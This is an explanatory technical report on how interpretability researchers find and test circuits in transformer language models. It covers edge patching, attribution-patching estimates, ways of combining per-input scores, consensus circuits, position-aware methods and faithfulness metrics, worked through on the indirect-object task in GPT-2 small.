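# Circuits for a single input and circuits for a whole dataset: how they are found, tested and compared in neural networks

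## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for some behaviour of the network. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. To find a circuit, a researcher first picks something the network does, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of internal connections, and the researcher searches them for the few that the behaviour depends on. Most published circuits cover a whole dataset of similar inputs, but researchers have more recently begun to look for circuits that cover a single input.

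Early work drew circuits between features, properties of the input that a person can recognise and that the network encodes in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Later studies drew them between the network's built-in parts, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues describe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), and researchers still use the term in both senses.

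### The network as a graph

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks never replace the vector they receive; they add to it. If $h^{l}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, then

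$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $a^{l}$ is the combined output of the layer's heads and $f^{l}$ the output of its MLP block. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one of its terms. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the sum. So a researcher can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the output. An edge runs from each component to every later one and represents the earlier component's output as part of the later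 component's input.

Even a small model has many edges. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. Each head reads the residual stream separately to form its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys together determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. With a separate edge for each of these three inputs, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

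A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes, and this choice affects what a circuit can show. Some studies treat the same head at different token positions as separate nodes. Others merge the positions to save computing time, so a head that has different functions at two positions appears as a single node.

### The running example

Much of the evidence on circuits concerns one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: collect the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26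 of the model's 144 attention heads and interpreted the circuit as carrying out roughly this rule. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

They built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and used each template in two name orders, ABBA and BABA. A is the indirect object (Mary) and B is the subject (John). The example above is ABBA because the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, and then the answer, Mary. The BABA version opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and continues as before. The rule and the answer are the same in both versions, which differ only in where the repeated name appears in the opening clause.

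The usual measure of the output is the logit difference:

$$M(x) = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of sentences, but the indirect object's average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't depend on the logits of those other words, and it doesn't change when part of the network raises both names' logits equally.

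To find out which components matter, researchers compare a clean input, which is the sentence under study, with a corrupted input that lacks the cue for the answer. IOI sentences can be corrupted in several ways. Wang and colleagues replace the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as answers. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".

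The choice of corrupted input affects the circuit because the comparison measures only what differs between the two inputs. An edge that carries the same activation in both runs scores zero, even if the network depends on it. These corrupted sentences all still mention people and describe someone giving something away, so a circuit found with them leaves out most of what makes the network predict a name there at all.

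### Patching one edge

Patching means replacing an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run. An edge $e$ goes from a component $u$ to a later component $v$.

1. Run the network on the corrupted input and store the output of $u$. Call it $z'_u$.
2. Run the network on the clean input. Store the output of $u$, now $z_u$, and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean input again. At $v$, take $z_u$ out of the sum that $v$ receives and put $z'_u$ in its place. Every other component still receives the ordinary output of $u$. The network then computes everything after $v$ afresh.
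4. Note the new logit difference and subtract the old one.

The result is the edge score for this input:

$$s(e; x) = M(x \mid e \leftarrow z'_u) - M(x)$$

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.9, the score is −0.6, which means the edge was carrying something that favours "Mary". A positive score means the edge was working against the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a closely related procedure, path patching, which also lets the change travel through any MLP blocks between the two components. When they patched the direct route from each head to the output, the logit difference fell sharply for a few late heads and rose for two others.

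Patching has many other names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Its variants test different things. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, as above, shows which edges the answer depends on. Nanda does the reverse, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it is enough by itself to restore the answer. Some researchers use no corrupted run and instead replace activations with zeros or an average. Wang and colleagues averaged over many three-name sentences built on the same template. Using such an average makes the measurement depend on other inputs even when only one sentence is under study.

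Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned patching into a search procedure called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's activation with the corrupted one. It then compares the predictions with those of the intact network using KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), averaged over the dataset. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next edge on the remaining graph. The result can therefore depend on the order in which edges are tested, and in one of their experiments it did. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a second year so that it is later than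 the first, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

### Estimating all the edges at once

Patching is slow because each edge needs its own run. Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences takes more than 32 million runs, and larger models have many more edges. Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge in the graph and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP:

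$$s_{\text{EAP}}(e; x) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M(x)$$

The bracket holds the change that a patch would make to the activation. The gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ gives the rate at which the logit difference responds to small changes in the input of $v$. Their product is the effect the patch would have if the network responded in a straight line. One gradient per destination serves all the edges that arrive there, since the input of $v$ is a plain sum and a small change has the same effect whichever edge delivers it. Two forward runs supply the activations, one backward pass supplies the gradients, and every edge then has its score. (Some papers define the score on a loss, −M, which reverses the sign.)

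EAP's estimates can be poor because the network does not respond linearly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching effects and found a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. Selecting edges only requires a method to rank many of the important ones near the top, which it can do even if it misjudges the size of most effects. However, an individual EAP score is an unreliable measure of an edge's effect.

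Some failures do more harm. The gradient describes the network only at the clean input. If the response happens to be flat there, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, even when a real patch would move the output a good deal. Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages them:

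$$s_{\text{EAP-IG}}(e; x) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$, without subscripts, are the token vectors of the entire clean and corrupted inputs as they enter the network. No sentence lies halfway between one with "John" and one with "Sally", so the blending must be done on these vectors, which requires the two inputs to have the same number of tokens. The activation difference in front is the same as before. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean input and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, so the method still needs little compute.

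They compared the two estimates with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scores correlated with the patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP scores always correlated less well. EAP-IG also generally produced better circuits. On subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", EAP circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP block. On IOI, the field's favourite example, circuits from either estimate levelled off at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the behaviour, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. Two circuits for the same IOI sentences can therefore differ merely because one researcher used patching and another used an estimate.

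### From edge scores to a circuit

Most methods now share one pipeline, which Rai, Geva and Yao set out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

1. Assemble a dataset of inputs that call for the behaviour, and score every edge on each input separately.
2. Average each edge's scores over the $n$ inputs $x_i$ in the dataset: $s_D(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(e; x_i)$.
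3. Rank the edges and keep those at the top.
4. Test the circuit on inputs held back from the scoring, and enlarge it until it preserves enough of the behaviour, generally 80% or more.

Each edge has a separate score for each input until the scores are averaged over the dataset. The average doesn't show which inputs an edge mattered for. In a dataset with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA sentences, an edge that scores −1 on every ABBA sentence and 0 on every BABA sentence has the same average as an edge that scores −0.5 on all of them. Rai and colleagues point out that this step assumes, without checking, that the network handles all the examples in the same way. Without the averaging, the remaining steps work for a single input. The researcher ranks that input's scores, keeps the top edges and tests the circuit on the same input, since there are no others to hold out. ACDC is harder to adapt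 in this way because it averages inside each pruning decision and produces no table of scores per input, so finding a circuit for one input requires a separate run on a dataset containing only that input.

To choose which edges to keep, researchers often rank them by the absolute value of their scores, so that the circuit includes edges that work against the right answer. Taking only the top-ranked edges can leave an attention head in the circuit with no inputs. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output with a greedy search, then delete any node that has no inputs or no outputs.

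Researchers score an edge by corrupting only that edge, but they test a circuit more strictly, by corrupting every edge outside it in a single run and measuring how much of the logit difference remains. The effects of single patches do not simply add up, so good scores do not guarantee a good circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads in IOI together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little compensated for the loss. Patching one edge at a time therefore cannot show whether an edge with a small score is unimportant or has a substitute.

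### Two questions

Researchers look for circuits to answer either a global question, how the network performs a task, or a local one, why it gave a particular answer to a particular input. Wu and Barez (2026) make this distinction in *Query Circuits* and argue that most circuit research has pursued only the global question. The two questions look much alike for IOI, since researchers designed its sentences so that one rule solves them all. They differ more clearly for ordinary inputs, such as Wu and Barez's example of a multiple-choice exam question about the cause of leg pain in a patient with sarcoidosis. A doctor may well want to know what produced the network's answer to such a question, but it is hard to think of a dataset of questions that all require the same ability.

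What counts as noise also depends on whether the question is global or local. Nanda notes that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to the logit for "Mary", compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of sentences with the names exchanged removes this bias. That helps with the global question, because a preference for common names is not part of identifying indirect objects. But a full answer to the local question would include the bias, because it favors the wrong name when the answer is "Mary".

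A circuit is a set of edges that a method returns. From those edges, a researcher still has to work out the mechanism, which is the computation the network carries out. Conmy and colleagues automate only the search for the circuit and leave people to form and test hypotheses about what each node does. Two methods, or two inputs, can yield different sets of edges even when the network carries out the same computation, and they may yield the same set when the computations differ.

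Terminology varies. Researchers call a circuit found for a dataset a task circuit, a capability circuit or just "the circuit" for a task. They call a circuit found for one input a query, prompt-specific, per-example or instance-level circuit. Wu and Barez use "query circuit" only for circuits made of the model's own components, and use "instance-level" also for circuits in a second, more readable network trained to imitate the model. In this report, a *dataset-level circuit* is one found for all the examples of a dataset, and a *single-input circuit* is one found for one input, whatever its nodes are.

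## How scores from single inputs are combined into a dataset-level circuit

Researchers usually build a dataset-level circuit by averaging each edge's scores across inputs. There are other ways to combine the scores, and the choice affects which edges end up in the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the whole procedure as a statistical problem, in which the scores are a sample and the circuit is an estimate made from that sample.

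### The circuit as an estimate

The starting point is a local score for one edge $e$, one clean input $x$ and one corrupted input $x'$:

$$S(e, x, x') = M(x) - M(x \mid e \leftarrow z'_u)$$

This is the patching score $s(e; x)$ with its sign reversed, so a positive score now means that the edge helps the right answer. (Méloux and colleagues keep the original sign.)

Real patching gives the local score exactly. Anyone who runs the same two inputs through the same network and patches the same edge gets the same number. A dataset-level circuit rests on a different quantity, the expected score over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of input pairs:

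$$\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,S(e, x, x')\,]$$

Nobody can run every possible pair, so researchers estimate $\mu(e)$ by the mean over a sample of $n$ pairs, and then apply a selection rule $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\hat{\mu}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i), \qquad C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat{\mu}(e)\}, \Lambda\big)$$

$\Lambda$ denotes the rule's settings, such as how many edges to keep and whether they must form connected paths. Applying the same rule directly to the local scores $S(e, x, x')$ gives a single-input circuit.

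The researcher chooses $\mathcal{D}$, which for IOI means choosing the 15 templates, the list of names, the proportions of ABBA and BABA sentences and the way of corrupting them. Changing any of these can change $\mu(e)$ even though the network stays the same. Collecting more data brings $\hat{\mu}(e)$ closer to $\mu(e)$ for the chosen distribution, but it can't show that the distribution was a good choice. Working with a single input removes most of this dependence, but the researcher still has to choose $x'$.

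Replacing patching with a fast estimate such as EAP introduces a second kind of error. Averaging over $n$ inputs shrinks random errors roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it doesn't shrink errors that go in the same direction on every input. For example, the gradient in EAP can underestimate an edge's effect on every sentence, and the average will then underestimate it too, however many sentences are included.

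### Four edges and four inputs

In this made-up example of averaging, four edges have the following local scores on four inputs, and the circuit can include only two edges.

| Edge | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean | Median | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
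| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Ranking the edges by mean score gives a dataset-level circuit of A and D. The circuit for input 1 is B and C, so the two circuits share no edges, even though both come from the same table and the same rule. The dataset-level circuit matches the single-input circuits for inputs 3 and 4, but it omits the strongest edge for each of the other inputs.

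Averaging does reduce random error in the scores. Suppose each score is an estimate that is off by about 0.3 in a random direction. On one input, A could easily score lower than D, or D lower than an edge that does nothing. The error in the mean falls to about 0.15 over four inputs and about 0.015 over 400, which is small enough to separate A from D. A researcher with only one input can't average out the error and so needs more accurate scores, ideally from real patching.

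Averaging is most likely to leave out edges that matter on few inputs. B has the largest single score in the table, but its three zeros bring its mean down to 0.4, just below D's. In general, an edge that matters only on a share $p$ of the inputs needs a score on those inputs of more than $1/p$ times the cutoff to get into the circuit. If an edge mattered only in sentences from one of the 15 IOI templates, and all the templates were equally common, its score on those sentences would have to be more than 15 times the cutoff.

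C, by contrast, drops out because its effects cancel. It has a large effect on every input, but it helps on two and hurts on two, so its mean is zero. In IOI, an edge that favours whichever name comes first in the sentence would behave this way, helping in ABBA sentences and hurting in BABA ones. Omitting C may be appropriate when describing the whole dataset, but an explanation of input 3 would then lack the edge that most influences the answer.

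In this example, the circuit also depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. If half the dataset looked like input 1 and the other half were divided equally among the other three, B's mean would be 0.8 and the circuit would be A and B. Even with the original distribution, random sampling can change the circuit. If we draw four inputs at random from these four, with repeats allowed, input 1 appears at least twice in about 26% of draws, and B is then always included. A difference of 0.05 in a mean can decide whether an edge is included, so the selection step can turn small changes in the scores into a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect in real models.

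### Medians, absolute values and signs

The mean is one of several possible summaries. The median also selects A and D here, but it penalizes rare edges even more than the mean does, because an edge that scores zero on more than half the inputs has a median of zero, however large its other scores are. The mean of absolute values selects C and A and still leaves out B. It measures the average size of an edge's effect regardless of direction, so the positive and negative scores of C no longer cancel.

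Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use both orders of operation. They study attribution patching for nodes, and they define a node's true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect. Their estimate instead takes absolute values first and then averages:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,\big| \quad \text{against} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat{S}|\,\big]$$

For C, the first gives 0 and the second 0.9. They chose the second so that positive and negative estimates on different prompts would be less likely to cancel and hide a node. The choice makes sense because they use attribution patching only to decide which nodes to test first with real patching. A node ranked too low might never be tested, while ranking one too high only adds an unnecessary test.

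Without that second step, taking absolute values also keeps random errors from cancelling. An edge with no effect, whose estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6, would have a mean absolute score of about 0.48 and would outrank D, even with more data.

Edges like C occur in real models. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data for the same task. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others, leaving aside edges with a mean close to zero. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, the figure on a multiple-choice task was 6.5%. Each score is an average over many inputs, and this average can only change sign between samples if the single-input scores include both signs. The share of edges with mixed signs across single inputs must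 therefore be at least this high.

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that such edges were noise and tried filtering them out. They draw $\tau$ new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement (a procedure called bootstrapping), score every edge on each one, and compute the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of the $\tau$ scores. They keep an edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

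lies wholly on one side of a threshold. With $\tau = 10$, as in their experiments, and a threshold of zero, the filter would normally remove C from the example. B would typically pass, with an interval of about 0.19 to 0.61. The filter is lenient, though. Since $\sigma_e$ already measures the spread of averages, the usual bootstrap interval would be $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$, which for B runs from about −0.28 to 1.08 and includes zero.

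Across six combinations of model and task, the filter always helped when the aim was to find edges that raise task performance. When the aim was to match the full model's behaviour, including whatever works against the right answer, it made the circuits worse in four of the six. This suggests that some of the edges it removed affected the model's behaviour and were not just noisy.

Sign also matters in the selection rule. On input 3, ranking by signed score selects A and D, but ranking by absolute score selects C and A. Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute value can select too many edges with negative scores. They instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. This brought circuits closer to the full model in three of the six cases, and the best share differed between models and tasks.

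They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, it reached much higher total scores but hardly improved faithfulness. They attribute this to a gap between EAP-IG scores and the true importance of edges. Another likely reason is that adding up separate scores ignores interactions between patches.

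Méloux and colleagues suggest penalising edges whose scores vary across the dataset. In the example, this would lower the scores of B and C further and make A and D a safer choice. It would also make the dataset-level circuit less like the circuits for inputs 1 and 2.

### Consensus circuits

All these rules combine the scores first and select edges afterwards. A consensus circuit reverses the order: the researcher finds a circuit for each input and then keeps the components that appear often enough. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define it for nodes. For each of $n$ inputs they keep the top $K$% of nodes by attribution score, which gives a single-input circuit $C_i$. If $V$ is the set of all nodes, the consensus circuit at threshold $P$ is

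$$\bar{C}_P = \Big\{\, c \in V : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \,\Big\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\}$ is 1 if the node is in the circuit for input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Li and Subramani use 1,000 inputs per task and vary $K$ from 1% to 30% and $P$ from 50% to 100%.

The same definition works for edges. In the example, if each input's circuit is its top two edges by signed score, the circuits are B and C for input 1, A and C for input 2, and A and D for inputs 3 and 4. A appears in three of the four circuits, C and D in two each, and B in one. The consensus circuit therefore contains only A at 75%, and A, C and D at 50%. Its size depends on how much the single-input circuits overlap, whereas ranking edges by their mean score always selects a preset number of them.

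A consensus circuit is based on how many single-input circuits contain each edge, and it ignores the size of the scores. B's 1.6 on input 1 counts for no more than D's 0.45 on input 3. C has a mean of zero but reaches the 50% consensus because it ranks high on the two inputs where it helps. An edge with a steady, moderate effect can also be left out entirely. If the single-input circuits used absolute scores, D would rank third or fourth on every input and appear in none of them, though it is in the circuit based on the mean. Researchers also have to test the consensus circuit separately, because it is assembled from pieces of other circuits and may not work as a circuit for any input.

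To measure how much the single-input circuits have in common with the consensus, Li and Subramani define Reuse@$P$:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\bar{C}_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Reuse@$P$% is the average, across inputs, of the share of each input's circuit that also belongs to the consensus circuit. In the example, the consensus circuit at 50% contains half of input 1's circuit and all of the other three circuits, so Reuse@50% is 87.5%. At 75%, it contains none of input 1's circuit and half of each of the others, so Reuse@75% is 37.5%. A reuse figure means little without its $P$, because raising this threshold can remove parts from the consensus circuit but never add them, so reuse can only fall or stay the same.

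Reuse also tends to rise with the size of the single-input circuits, because larger circuits from the same network overlap more by chance. But chance alone would not produce a consensus at the settings Li and Subramani use. If each circuit were a random 30% of the nodes, each node would appear in about 30% of the circuits, and with 1,000 inputs almost no node would reach 50%.

### Token positions

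An edge between two components exists separately at every token position, so for each input it can have a score at each position instead of the single score used so far. In the IOI sentence, an edge might carry important information at the second "John" but nothing useful at "store". A researcher studying one sentence can keep these scores separate. Most automatic methods add them up because, in a dataset of sentences with different lengths, the seventh token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another.

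When scores are added over positions, positive and negative scores within a single input cancel, just as they do across inputs when scores are averaged. Small scores can also add up, so that an edge that scores 0.1 at each of 12 positions totals 1.2 and outranks an edge that scores 1.0 at the one position where it matters.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using EAP scores for GPT-2 small on IOI. They first ranked edges by adding absolute scores over all positions and examples. They then ranked them by adding signed scores over positions before taking absolute values, which allows cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% when the same rule was used on different subsets of the data, so sampling explains little of the difference. A third ranking, based on each edge's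 largest absolute score at any position, differed from the first by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every component a separate node at each token position. Ordinary EAP can score the edges within a position. It has no edges between positions, where attention heads move information, so PEAP adds three for each head and each pair of positions: one for the query at the position that reads, and one each for the key and the value at the position it reads from. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces that single query, key or value with its corrupted version and recomputes the head's output:

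$$S(e, x, x') \approx (z_h - z^{*}_h)^{\top}\, \nabla_h M(x)$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's ordinary output at the reading position, $z^{*}_h$ is its output after the replacement, and $\nabla_h M(x)$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. The gradient only has to approximate what happens after the head, which matters because attention is strongly nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching often misses important queries and keys when a head's attention is almost entirely on one token, and they also recompute the attention before using a gradient.

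For GPT-2 small on ABBA sentences, the position-aware graph has about 593,000 edges on average, about 18 times as many as the graph that merges positions. For Llama-3-8B, it has nearly 26 million.

Haklay and colleagues first tried PEAP with GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, the later-year task mentioned earlier. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". In the corrupted prompt, the starting year ends in "01", and $M$ is the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. All the prompts have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role throughout, so scores can safely be averaged position by position. They used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them, and compared circuits with about 32 to 131,000 edges. Position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of position-agnostic ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

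Part of this reduction in size comes from how edges are counted. When a position-agnostic method selects an edge, it has to include it at every position, and each copy adds to the circuit's size. In a 12-token prompt, one useful edge can bring 11 useless copies. But the copies also make the circuit harder to interpret, because a component appears to matter at positions where it does nothing.

### Aligning inputs of different lengths

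Few datasets are as regular as Greater-Than. For the others, Haklay and colleagues use a schema: an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might have the label "Subject", and in another prompt "Black Plague" would have the same label despite its extra tokens. PEAP first scores the edges of each prompt token by token. It then adds up the scores that belong to the same pair of spans and averages the totals over the dataset:

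$$\hat{\mu}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{e' \in f_i(e)} S(e', x_i, x'_i)$$

In this formula, $e$ is an edge between spans, and $f_i(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that correspond to it in input $i$. A greedy search builds the circuit from the span-level edges with the highest absolute scores. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers replace each span-level edge with all its token-level edges, so the circuit's size can vary between prompts.

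Scores within a span still add up and can still cancel, so the choice of spans matters. Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write others. For Greater-Than, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two, which the corruption changes. Small circuits based on Claude's schema were less faithful. When the researchers also gave Claude the tokens that most influenced GPT-2 small's output, it split the year as the human schema did, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful. On IOI and a test of gender bias, position-aware circuits from either kind of schema reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-agnostic ones.

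A schema also requires its spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. The two names swap places between ABBA and BABA sentences, so a schema covering both kinds cannot give each name its own role and would have to mix their scores in a single span. Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI into two datasets with a circuit for each. They did this because of word order, and the split does not show whether GPT-2 small also uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of sentence.

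Researchers need to align a single input's circuit only when they compare it with another circuit. Li and Subramani avoid this step by merging positions, which lets them compare the circuits of any two inputs but ignores where in the sentence each component matters.

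## Measuring faithfulness on one input and over a dataset

To test a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and see how much of the network's output survives. Let $M_C(x)$ be the logit difference on input $x$ when only circuit $C$ still carries clean activations. A good test result can support any of three claims:

- **One input:** $M_C(x)$ is close to $M(x)$ for the sentence under study.
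- **The average:** the mean of $M_C$ over a dataset is close to the mean of $M$.
- **Every input:** $M_C(x)$ is close to $M(x)$ for every $x$ in some domain, such as all the sentences that fit the IOI templates.

A circuit that matches the full model on every input also matches it on any one input and on average, but neither of those implies the other or a match on every input. A circuit that works on one sentence may fail on the next. It can also match the model's average without matching the model on any single input, if it overshoots on half of the inputs and undershoots on the rest. Most evidence for published circuits concerns the average.

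### Local and global sufficiency

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find a small circuit that preserves the output exactly. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, and defined a circuit as a subset of neurons that runs with all the others removed. If $N(x)$ is the network's output and $N_C(x)$ the circuit's, the two problems for a maximum size $u$ are:

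$$\text{local: } \exists\, C,\ |C| \le u:\ N_C(x) = N(x) \qquad\quad \text{global: } \exists\, C,\ |C| \le u,\ \forall x:\ N_C(x) = N(x)$$

They prove that the local problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it once on $x$. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find such a circuit for every network in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the network's size.

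The proof starts from a graph problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether a set of points, some of them joined by lines, contains $k$ points that are all joined to one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each point and one for each line. A line's neuron fires only if the circuit includes the neurons for both its endpoints, and the output neuron needs $k(k-1)/2$ active line neurons. A circuit of $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons can then preserve the output only if it includes the neurons for $k$ points that are all joined to one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the graph problem fast.

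The global problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because the circuit has to agree with the network on all $2^n$ possible combinations of values for $n$ binary inputs.

A single-input circuit is easy to check but can still be hard to find. Finding one within a size limit remains hard for shallow networks, as does finding one close to the smallest possible size. The problem becomes easy if the researcher drops the size limit and asks only for a circuit that preserves the output on $x$ and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The researcher can find one by removing neurons in any order and locating the step at which the output changes. Such a circuit may also contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well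 suited to finding circuits of this kind.

These are worst-case results about exact equality, and trained networks may be easier to analyse than the ones in the proofs. "Local" here covers any finite set of known inputs, so a dataset of 1,000 IOI sentences also counts as local if the circuit must match the network on each sentence. The analysis does not cover averages over a dataset.

### The normalised score and where it breaks

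In practice, researchers accept approximate matches. They usually place the circuit's output on a scale that runs from the corrupted run to the clean one:

$$F(C; x) = \frac{M_C(x) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

This is normalised faithfulness. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the network, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. For a dataset, researchers usually average each of the three quantities over the inputs before dividing.

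Nothing in the formula keeps $F$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides makes the problem easier to see:

$$F(C; x) - 1 = \frac{M_C(x) - M(x)}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

The circuit's error is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so an error of 0.2 logits moves the score by about 0.06 when the gap is 3.5, but by 2 when the gap is 0.1. If the gap is negative, a circuit that falls short of the network scores above 1. If the gap is zero, the score is undefined. These problems are rare on IOI because its designers chose sentences with a large gap.

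Wu and Barez ran into the problem on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They corrupt a question by replacing its text with "Which is the most possible answer?" but keep the options. The network can still prefer one option, for instance because of its position in the list. The three examples below are marketing questions given to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model with 386,713 edges. $M$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

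| Question | Edges in circuit | $M(x)$ | $M(x')$ | Gap | $M_C(x)$ | Error | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

(Wu and Barez give $F$ as 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. The small differences come from rounding in the other columns.)

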